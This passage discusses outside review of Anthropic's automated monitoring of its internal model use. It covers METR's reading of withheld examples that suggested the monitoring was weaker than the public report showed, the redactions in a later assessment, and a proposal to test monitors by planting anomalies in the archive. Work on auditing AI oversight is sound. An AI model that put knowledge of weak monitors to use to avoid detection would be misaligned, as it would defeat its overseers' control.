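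The public *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors its internal use of models, including a section on evaluations of the automated monitoring. METR read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report can't check that judgement without the examples.

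Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept their conclusions. Their position was weaker in another respect, because they worked only from Anthropic's report and couldn't test the monitoring themselves.

Greater access doesn't necessarily mean that the public sees more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that the redacted evidence exists.

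An outside evaluator might get around some of this secrecy by preparing anomalies to be added to the company's archive. The company would then publish how many its monitors and staff caught, how many false alarms they raised and what kinds of anomaly the test included, without releasing any confidential transcripts. Because the company has good reason to guard its archive, it might appoint one person from outside the monitoring team to insert the files and tell nobody else where they are.
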